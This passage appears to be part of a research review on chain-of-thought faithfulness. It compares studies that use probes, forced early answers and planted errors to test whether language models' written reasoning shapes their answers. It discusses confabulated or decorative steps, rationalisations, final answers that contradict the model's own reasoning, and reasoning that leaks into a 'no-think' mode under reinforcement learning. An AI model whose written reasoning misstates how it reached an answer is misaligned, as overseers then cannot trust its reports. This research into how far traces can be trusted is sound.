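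Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven benchmarks with the logit lens, a method that applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to get probabilities for the next token. They counted a step as committed if the probability of the correct answer was above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to 91.6% for another on knowledge questions. Because the method tracks the correct answer, a model firmly set on a wrong one counts as uncommitted.

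When activations and text disagreed, the most common pattern was what Li and colleagues call a confabulated step, in which the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. These steps made up 58.0% of the 168,302 detected mismatches. In a closer analysis of 314 responses that contained confabulated steps, 30.9% of all steps were confabulated, and the committed answer never changed during those steps.

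Two other groups defined commitment differently. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the smaller GPT-OSS find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. They define commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move never changes. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut a trace and let the model continue freely eight times. They count a model as committed once at least six or seven of the eight continuations, depending on the model, reach the correct answer.

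| Study | Moment of commitment | Share of the trace after it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest rise in the answer's probability | 32–57% (GPT-OSS), 77–87% (Gemma 4) |
| Okcu and colleagues | Last change of the preferred move | 51% (median) |
| Wang and Zhu | Most free continuations are correct | 52–88% |

The studies also disagree on how suddenly a model settles on its answer. Okcu and colleagues found that the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and that the probability of its eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 early in the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. Their task was a choice among four moves, unlike a mathematics problem, where one line of working can supply the missing number.

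### How far traces can be shortened

If the end of a trace is unnecessary, a developer can save computation by stopping the model early. In their main summary, Boppana and colleagues report that stopping R1 once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In their detailed results, however, the savings were 68% on MMLU-Redux at a 95% confidence threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond at an 80% threshold, each with 97% of the original accuracy. The probe supplied the answers in these tests, so the results show that the information was present but don't show that R1 itself would have given those answers.

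Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a model had no answer yet, a passing guess or its final answer. When the probe signaled a final answer, they stopped the reasoning and had the model respond. On MATH-500, the median saving was 35% of tokens for GPT-OSS, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma 4. The effect on performance was negligible, as they describe it, only in cautious settings. Stopping at the first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. Using the probe still worked better than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length.

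Li and colleagues compared places to cut the reasoning, but did not measure total savings. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than when they cut one or two steps away. The advantage was 8.0 points on a logical deduction task, but there was no clear difference on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. In each response they cut at the confabulated step with the highest answer probability, which would favour that cut even if some later steps mattered.

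A second test avoids part of this problem by keeping the whole trace. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from another response, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The same replacement elsewhere in the trace lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Both effects are small, probably because removing a single step usually doesn't change the answer.

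### Unnecessary text can still change the answer

A forced answer that matches the final one shows that the model did not need the rest of the trace, but a different trace might still have led to a different answer. Suppose a model finds an answer, checks its calculation and sees no mistake. Cutting the check doesn't change the answer, but the model might have changed it if the check had found a mistake. Early answering gives the same result for this model as for one that would have ignored the mistake.

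Scalena and colleagues tested this by shifting some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5. They changed numbers either before or after the model committed to an answer, then asked it for the answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before commitment | Answer unchanged, errors after commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

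Errors before commitment did far more damage, as the researchers expected, but the answer still changed in 28% of cases when half the later numbers were wrong. The tail could therefore influence the answer even though it was unnecessary in these traces. The comparison may also overstate the importance of the early text. Traces with late errors still contained the correct early working, but the researchers removed the tail from traces with early errors, so the model could not use it to recover.

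Later text does sometimes overturn an answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python code. After R1 had gone through the options, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a question that can mislead a model into answering "walk" when the right answer is "drive". In five of the six responses that ended with "drive", the activations still indicated "walk" shortly before the model wrote its choice. Six responses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

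Further reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. When Wang and Zhu tested Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, 81% of continuations from the midpoint of a reasoning trace reached the right answer, but only 68% of those from the 90% point did.

Some definitions of commitment make such reversals hard to see. Okcu and colleagues, for example, define it as the last change in the model's preferred answer, so a late correction only makes the moment of commitment later. The text after that moment appears, by definition, to have no effect on the answer, and only editing the trace can show whether it could have.

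### What forced answers and probes pick up

During training, models are rarely cut off and forced to answer. Wang and Zhu measured the effect of doing this by comparing forced answers with free continuations from the same point. After 10% of the trace, Qwen3-32B's forced answer was right on 34% of MATH-500 problems, but at least six of eight free continuations were right on about 70% of the problems. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, all eight continuations were right, but the forced answer was 50 and remained 50 after 80% of the trace.

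Wang and Zhu conclude that the model often has the answer before it can state it on demand. But the model keeps reasoning during a free continuation, so a correct answer there may show only that it can still solve the problem. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of the problems in a normal run, and continuations from the question alone should succeed about as often. A high success rate after 10% of the trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has already settled on an answer, and the figure of 52% to 88% probably overstates how much text comes after it settles.

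Forced answers can thus make a model look less settled than it is. They can also make it look more settled, since a model that can answer a question directly may do so only when asked. In that case, the test detects the ability to answer rather than an earlier decision, so it is more useful for judging whether the model needs its trace than for judging when it decided. Boppana and colleagues saw another sign of distortion in two distilled models, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probe's predictions did not.

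Probes have a different weakness: they can detect whatever makes an answer easy to predict, and so predict it correctly even when the model hasn't yet decided. *Why2Speak* (2026) includes a control for this in a study of a model that can choose not to act. A predictor given only the text scored 0.631, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the activations scored no better than 0.68 at any of three points in the first three-quarters of the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end. Without the control, the early probe scores might have looked like evidence of a weak early decision. Boppana and colleagues' study has no comparable baseline for how well the question alone predicts R1's answer.

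Even information that is specific to a model's activations may not affect its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carried digits in addition problems from the activations of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. For 64 pairs of problems that differed in one carry, Dalton then swapped the part of the activations that seemed to represent that carry. The swap produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may not use the information, or the method may have missed the place where the model uses it.

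Changing the activations can give stronger evidence. When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed activations along the direction their probe associated with calling a tool, the model's decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision, which suggests that in those cases the early activations shaped both the reasoning and the decision. Li and colleagues removed the direction for the answer's token and changed whether a response was correct in up to 55% of cases. That figure comes from 20 problems and the most effective of several intervention strengths. Some of the altered responses were repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model's output.

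### What these studies can say about training

Boppana et al. and Scalena et al. studied finished models, which differ in size, architecture and data as well as in training. GPT-OSS's answer settles later in its reasoning than Gemma 4's, but any of these differences could explain this.

Li and colleagues compare Qwen2.5 models with distilled R1 models of the same size and architecture. With distillation, agreement between activations and text hardly changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion, mostly because of a single benchmark. The kind of mismatch changed more clearly. At 32 billion parameters, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share of steps in which activations and text strongly disagreed rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. The distilled models were trained on traces from a model that had gone through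 both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Dalton followed one model through three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred and rejected responses, and RLVR. Probes read the carried digits about equally well after the first stage and the last. The traces became more useful, however, which probes alone would not have shown. When each version had to answer from a trace written by another, all three were most accurate with traces from the RLVR version. This suggests that RLVR, or the data used with it, improved how the model writes its reasoning more than how it uses it.

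In *Drop the Act* (2026), Parekh and Goyal used GRPO to train a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, varying only the reward between runs. One run rewarded correct code, and another also deducted a small amount for length. A third gave no credit to responses that, according to a probe, continued after the right answer was already available.

| Reward | Responses the probe flagged as running on | Problems solved |
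|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 26.7% | 21.4% |
| Correct code, minus a length penalty | 37.4% | 22.9% |
| Correct code, filtered by the probe | 7.6% | 18.3% |

The length penalty did not help, and the apparent increase may be due to chance because there were only 131 test problems. The filter had a clear effect. Although the filter and the score relied on the same probe, a separate judge without access to the probe's output also rated more of the filtered traces as free of unnecessary reasoning, 73% compared with 49%. The filtered model solved four fewer problems than the first model, too small a difference to show that filtering reduced accuracy.

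An outcome reward alone therefore left idle text that a more specific reward could remove, as the theory predicts for steps that don't affect the chance of success. The experiment does not show whether the outcome reward had added any of that text, because the model had already learned from R1 to write long traces. A shorter trace also doesn't necessarily have more influence on the answer, because a model that works out its answer directly from the question could satisfy the filter by writing less without depending more on what it writes.

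## Evidence from altering the reasoning and watching the answer

Early answering can't show whether a different reasoning trace would have led to a different answer, so researchers also edit traces. Some replace the whole trace. Fu and colleagues used random text, and another group swapped traces in models that rate image quality. Editing a single step or inserting a short argument stays closer to normal use and shows which parts of a trace matter.

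### One altered step, three outcomes

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) illustrates the test with a sum about apples. A model works out that someone with 5 apples who buys 3 more has 5 + 3 = 8. The researchers change the 3 to a 7, so that the step reads 5 + 7 = 12, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.

| Outcome | How the model continues | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
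| It ignores the error | She has 8 apples | 8 |
| It repairs the error | The problem gives 3, not 7, so the total is 8 | 8 |
| It follows the error | She has 12 apples | 12 |

One way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to insert an error into one of the steps. If the model follows the error, the step influenced its answer. If the model ignores the error, that suggests it wasn't using the step. But the model may also notice the error and correct it, which gives the same final answer as ignoring it, even though the model had to read the step and check it against the question. A test that records only final answers can therefore underestimate how much the model uses its reasoning.

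Even when an error in the trace doesn't change a model's answer, the trace as a whole may still affect it, because the model can write a correct calculation later and take its answer from that.

### Models follow more errors on harder questions

Jia and Mu ran the test on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered a step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. This produced 21,238 continuations across GSM8K, the exam questions of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They changed a number or an arithmetic operation on GSM8K and altered the text on MMLU and BBH, for example by saying that a wrong option was clearly right.

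| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the edit | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error ignored | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Error repaired | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Error followed | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed the error more often on harder questions, as one would expect if reasoning influences the answer more when the model needs it more. But the edits on GSM8K were numerical and the others were not, so the type of edit could explain part of the difference. It can't explain the difference between MMLU and BBH, because Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of text edit on both. Every kind misled the model more often on BBH, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

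To separate difficulty from type of edit on the arithmetic questions, they also tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks. Gemma followed 6.5% of the errors in the first case and 64.5% in the second. Those two figures differ in both difficulty and type of edit, so the fairer comparisons run along the rows of this table:

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
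|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty matters for both types of edit, but far more for numerical ones. The type of edit also makes a difference of 46 points on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. The hardest level in that regression contained only numerical edits, so difficulty's share probably includes part of the 46-point difference. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 68.1% of errors that added 1 to a number and 64.5% of errors that more than doubled it.

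Following an error doesn't always mean the model needed its trace to calculate something. Among MMLU subjects, the rate of following errors ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts", a small set of questions that mostly test recall. Writing out steps can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it is more likely that Gemma was unsure and accepted the option stated in the edited trace. Jia and Mu also measured difficulty by accuracy with a trace, not by how much the trace adds to accuracy, so their results fit the theory's prediction but don't test it directly.

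### Whether the model ignored the error or repaired it

Deciding whether reasoning is decorative requires distinguishing ignored errors from repaired ones, and this distinction is the least reliable part of the data. Jia and Mu used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to classify the continuations that simple rules could not. They then had it classify all 15,336 continuations in which Gemma had not followed the error, using four versions of the instructions. The share classed as ignored errors ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The result depended heavily on how the instructions treated a continuation that used the right number without mentioning the wrong one.

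Two people also labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but with the published labels only 76.0%. They judged that the model had ignored the error in 86 of 119 continuations that the published labels count as repairs, so the true repair rate is probably lower than the published one.

The figures for followed errors are more reliable, except on BBH, where the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sets, the annotators found that Gemma followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the published labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so BBH still had the highest rate and GSM8K the lowest.

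A model that silently returns to the right answer may also be using its trace more than it seems to. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's thinking section, the part of its output marked off as reasoning. In one case, a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct final answer of $18.

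With errors planted in the reasoning of three distilled R1 models, 55% to 78% of GSM8K responses combined a wrong conclusion in the thinking section with a right final answer, and fewer than 6% repaired the error openly. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its thinking section in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. Without planted errors, each model gave a right answer after wrong thinking in at most 1.9% of cases.

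Phan and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the distilled models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again from the question. They hid the question, so that a model had only the corrupted trace to work from, and still found right answers after wrong thinking. The information for those answers must have come from the trace, whose earlier lines contained enough to redo the calculation. A trace can therefore influence the answer even if the answer contradicts the trace's conclusion.

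### A distilled model that rarely follows errors

Jia and Mu repeated their test on two other models: Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

| Share of errors followed | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

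They attribute the distilled model's low rates to reinforcement learning, which they think gave it a habit of checking its work. But DeepSeek made this model by distillation, so only its teacher, R1, went through reinforcement learning. If training explains the difference, the direct cause is that the model learned to imitate traces containing many checks, and reinforcement learning contributed only through R1.

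The comparison has other weaknesses. Jia and Mu did not test the Qwen model from which DeepSeek made the distilled one, so the low rates could predate distillation. They also altered the numbered steps that the model writes after its thinking section, so if that section was still in the context, the model could have recovered the right values from it. The distilled model answered only 38.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly in their set-up, compared with about 85% in public tests, so it may not have been working normally. Phan and colleagues, who altered the thinking section, found very few open repairs in distilled models on GSM8K, which is further reason to doubt that distillation reliably teaches a model to correct itself.

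### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) compared versions of the same model after different training. Its benchmark has 7,186 items from seven tasks, including mathematics, code, legal questions and reviews of scientific papers. For each item, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of a model's thinking section, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested twelve open models and kept only the items where the argument contradicted the conclusion the model had reached on its own.

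They call a model's reasoning faithful on an item if it meets two conditions:

- Influence: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both.
- Consistency: the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, unless the model points out the flaw that made it change course. This must hold both with and without the inserted argument.

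By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Most of these failures were of consistency, so the figure is not the share of reasoning that was decorative. In nine of the twelve models, the largest group of failures were outputs that became inconsistent after the insertion, for example by silently dropping the flawed argument or giving an answer that didn't match the new reasoning.

The influence condition also differs from influence on the answer. A model meets the condition if its reasoning reaches a new conclusion but its answer stays the same. For OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, this happened in about half of the cases that met the condition. A model fails the condition if it rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original conclusion, even if it explains exactly what was wrong. In the apple example, a model that repaired the error would fail, as would one that ignored it.

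With that in mind, these are the percentages of faithful outputs for two 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo from Xiaomi and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

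Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by about 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards are responsible, since they depend on format and correct answers, not on coherent reasoning. However, MiMo's score hardly fell when reinforcement learning started from the base model, which the rewards alone don't obviously explain. The combination with SFT seems to matter, though two model families are too few to be sure.

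It is also unclear whether the lower scores mean that the reasoning had less influence. Han and colleagues break down the failures for both MiMo versions trained with reinforcement learning, and their figures imply the following shares of all outputs:

| MiMo-7B version | Failed mainly on influence | Inconsistent after the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 16% | 22% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 37% | 15% |

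The version with both kinds of training therefore scored lower because it returned to its original conclusion more often. It may have given its trace less weight, or it may have become better at recognising a bad argument. The influence condition counts both as failures. Counting how often each version openly refuted the argument would help to distinguish the two explanations. The same breakdown for the SFT-only version would show whether the change came with reinforcement learning or was already present after SFT.

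The results by task raise the same question. On mathematics, the MiMo version with both kinds of training scored 7.1%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 33.5%. Across all twelve models, lack of influence caused 54% of the failures on mathematics and 51% of those on code, the highest shares of any task. About 70% of the mathematics items come from GSM8K, where Gemma also ignored most of the errors that Jia and Mu planted.

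### Scoring steps one at a time

Averages over whole traces can hide large differences between steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by slightly changing its numbers and making the model answer immediately afterwards. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. In each case they measure how much the probability of the model's original answer changes:

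effect with earlier steps intact = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered)

effect with earlier steps altered = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered)

score = average size of the two effects, ignoring their signs

Suppose a model has already found the answer and then checks it. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check might lower the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. With the earlier steps altered, an intact check might raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.70. The score averages these two differences, (0.01 + 0.50) / 2, which is about 0.26. The check wasn't needed here, but the model could use it to recover from an earlier mistake, which a test that altered only the check would have missed.

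Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has over a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same trace, and a few steps had most of the influence on the answer. In a distilled R1 model's answers to AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

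Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces after cutting the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its average trace on competition problems shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Supervised fine-tuning can remove some decorative text from a model's reasoning if the training examples have already been stripped of it.

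Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also make the model answer at once, but they compare the altered, shortened trace with the complete original. They measure the model's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the best alternative:

score = 100 × (margin with full trace − margin with altered trace) / size of margin with full trace

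If altering a step cuts the margin from 8 to 2, the step scores 75. On GSM8K, the average score was 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B and about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek coding model. Jia and Mu found that Gemma ignored 94.5% of the errors they introduced on the same set of questions, but they let the model keep writing, so it could redo the calculation, while Ye and colleagues did not. Together, the results suggest that Gemma needs some written working to solve these problems but doesn't need any particular line of it. Part of the drop in the margin comes from the missing later steps rather than the error, a limitation that Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

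On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the average was 84.3 for the DeepSeek model, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma's margin was larger with an altered and shortened trace than with the full one, although Gemma answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. All three models have between 6 and 10 billion parameters, so neither the task nor model size determines how much a trace matters.

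Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then fades, but their results vary more than that. Influence peaked at step 5 of 8 for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. On PrOntoQA, it peaked at the last of 16 steps for both Llama and the DeepSeek model, so it could not fade afterward.

Other tests differ on whether early or late steps influence the answer more. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted early in the trace and 22.5% of those planted late. The difference probably depends on whether the test lets the model continue reasoning after the altered step. If the model must answer immediately after an early step, it may still have several calculations left to do, so altering that step changes little. An early error can affect more of the later steps when the model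 is allowed to continue.

The two groups also disagree on whether researchers can control a step's influence by changing the model's activations. Jia and Mu tried to change how Gemma reacted to errors by pushing its activations along the direction a probe associated with following them. This had no effect in 11,556 trials. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error. Zhao and colleagues report more success with a direction based on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, which they added only to the tokens of the step they had altered. Adding this direction could make a model follow an error it had ignored, and adding the reverse could make it disregard one it had followed. How the network represents a step may therefore matter more than the network's general state while it writes the continuation, but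 the studies differ in too many ways to be certain.

A low score for individual steps does not prove that the model wrote its reasoning after deciding. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a step-removal score with human judgements of whether a trace was faithful. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 when annotators judged the trace faithful and 0.405 when they judged it a rationalisation. The researchers suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a rationalisation may be tied closely to its answer. They did not test this explanation, and the annotators judged the traces from the text alone, without knowing what happened in the network.

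### Testing only the questions a model got right

Jia and Mu, like Ye and colleagues, used only questions the model had first answered correctly. If the answer becomes wrong after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. But a model may treat its reasoning differently on questions it gets wrong. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the traces annotators labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers, so a test restricted to right answers would miss most of them.

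Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out the size of the bias. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an edit. The difference between the result for initially correct questions and the result for all questions is:

gap = covariance of A and C / share of questions answered correctly

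In 1,000 arithmetic tasks, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave the right new answer after 50.7% of edits to its reasoning. Among the tasks it had first answered correctly, the figure was 58.1%, a gap of 7.4 points from the overall rate. The gap would be zero if success after an edit were unrelated to whether the first answer was correct, or if the model had first answered every task correctly. Among the remaining tasks, the success rate after edits was about 43%. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and only the largest of these was statistically significant.

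These figures may not hold for edited traces, because Pan and Pan did not edit the models' own reasoning. They changed a value in the task, presented the new version separately, and checked whether the model solved it. A model that can solve one arithmetic task is more likely to solve a close variant, so a positive gap is expected. The formula applies to any such test, but planted errors could produce a gap of a different size or sign.

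Jia and Mu respond to the objection by arguing that selection biases the results in the same direction at every level of difficulty, so the comparison between levels still holds. This doesn't fully resolve the objection, because the size of the bias could differ between levels. They kept 86% of the GSM8K questions but only 58% of those from BBH.

Their main contrast, between BBH and GSM8K, holds even in the worst case if every question counts equally. If Gemma would have followed no errors on the BBH questions they left out, its overall BBH rate would still be 0.579 × 40.9%, or about 24%. If it would have followed every error on the omitted GSM8K questions, its overall GSM8K rate would be 0.865 × 3.9% + 13.5%, or about 17%. But with the human annotators' lower figure of 24% for BBH, the minimum BBH rate drops to 14%, so the order is no longer guaranteed, though only an extreme bias would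 reverse it.

RFEval has a less obvious form of the same problem. Its inserted arguments always support a wrong answer, and an item counts only if the model's own conclusion differed from that answer. On tasks graded only as correct or incorrect, this mostly selects questions the model got right. For Olmo 3, 42% of items qualified with the base model and 70% after SFT, so those two scores come from rather different sets of questions. The comparison between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning is safer, since similar shares of items qualified for both Olmo (70% and 73%) and MiMo (74% and 72%).

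Selecting only questions the model answers correctly matters most when training raises accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 easy questions correctly before training and follows 10% of the errors planted in its traces. After training, it also answers 30 hard questions correctly and follows 50% of the errors planted in those traces. The measured rate rises from 10% to 23%, though nothing has changed on the original 60. To measure how training changes the reasoning's influence on answers, researchers would have to compare the two versions on the same questions, including those that only one version gets right.

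## Controlled experiments with outcome-only reinforcement learning

A researcher who trains a model and tests it before and after knows how it behaved at the start, what tasks it was trained on and what was rewarded. Outsiders rarely know all of this about a finished model. Because training is expensive, these experiments are small, and most use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a single kind of task. Yu and colleagues ran the broadest one, training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, one at a time, and rewarding only the final answer.

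### Two scores for a trace

Yu and colleagues compute CIR by early answering after every token of a trace, each time recording the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. If the trace has T tokens, p(k) is that probability after the first k tokens and p(T) is the probability after the whole trace:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are. With h(p) again standing for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p:

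JS(a, b) = h((a + b) / 2) − (h(a) + h(b)) / 2

The divergence is 0 when a and b are equal, and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Two invented traces of five tokens give very different scores:

| Probability of the final answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likely from the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
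| Answer likely only near the end | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the first trace, the first two tokens contribute 0.007 each and the rest contribute nothing. In the second, the first three contribute 0.62 each and the fourth contributes 0.21. Dividing that total by five gives 0.41.

Because CIR is an average over tokens, it also falls when a model keeps writing after the answer has settled. If the second trace ran on for five more tokens with the probability still at 0.95, its CIR would drop to 0.21, although the reasoning had changed the answer just as much. A low CIR can therefore mean that the trace has little effect on the answer or that it continues long after the answer has settled.

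The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures what an outside reader can get from the trace, which is closer to readability than to influence on the model's answer. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from a trace and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer by following the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't.

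### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues took their tasks from ReasoningGym, which has more than 100, and mostly chose ones on which the 3B model already had some success but could improve. For each task they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight responses per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The starting model could follow instructions but had not been trained with RLVR.

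CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. SR fell on 17. The outcome reward lowered the influence of the traces about as often as it raised it, roughly as one would expect from a reward that is the same whether or not the answer depends on the trace. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because the comparison appears to use one training run per task.

Tasks whose traces had more influence before training tended to have more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between starting and final CIR. The correlation for SR was 0.62. This makes sense if reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already sometimes writes, but a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

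Gains in accuracy were a poor guide to how much more the reasoning influenced answers. They had a correlation of 0.17 with changes in CIR, which could easily be chance, and 0.57 with changes in SR. According to Yu and colleagues, the two scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

### The same model trained to answer at once

To test whether the reasoning had helped the model learn, Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same tasks without reasoning. They changed only the instructions and the prompt, which now started the answer right after the question, so the model could not write a reasoning trace first.

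On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished 5.3 percentage points less accurate, on average, than the model trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, it finished 18 points more accurate. At least for averages over groups of tasks, these results fit the theory's main prediction that influence should increase with the gap between what a network can learn with a trace and without one.

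Something similar may happen with images. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning without written reasoning can beat reinforcement learning with it on classification tasks, especially in smaller models.

The control does not show why a model does equally well without reasoning. The task may not need any, or the model may never have learned to reason about it usefully. The low-scoring tasks probably include both kinds. On eight of them, training the model on a few dozen expert traces before reinforcement learning raised both accuracy and CIR, so written reasoning could help on those tasks, but the model had not learned to use it from the outcome reward alone. In the theory's terms, the chance of a right answer did not vary among the traces the model happened to write,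 but it did vary among all the traces the model could have written.

A direct-answer control must also prevent the model from reasoning anywhere in its output. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO in a "no-think" mode, which puts an empty reasoning section before the response but doesn't stop the model from reasoning in the response itself. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average response to AIME problems grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, words and phrases such as "wait" became ten times as common, and accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The researchers then reset the small part of the activations that distinguishes thinking mode from no-think mode to the original model's values, which removed 75% of the accuracy gain.

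If Yu and colleagues had used a mode like this as their control, they would have compared one kind of written reasoning with another. The result also complements theirs. The original Qwen3 model solved 74% of the AIME problems in its normal reasoning mode and only 17% in no-think mode, so written reasoning helps greatly on these problems. On these problems, a reward for right answers brought reasoning back into responses that were supposed to omit it.

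### Geometry and matrices

Two of the 40 tasks show how the traces changed. One asks for properties of a triangle, such as the point where its altitudes meet. After training, the 3B model's traces for this task contained slopes, line equations and intersection calculations, and CIR rose.

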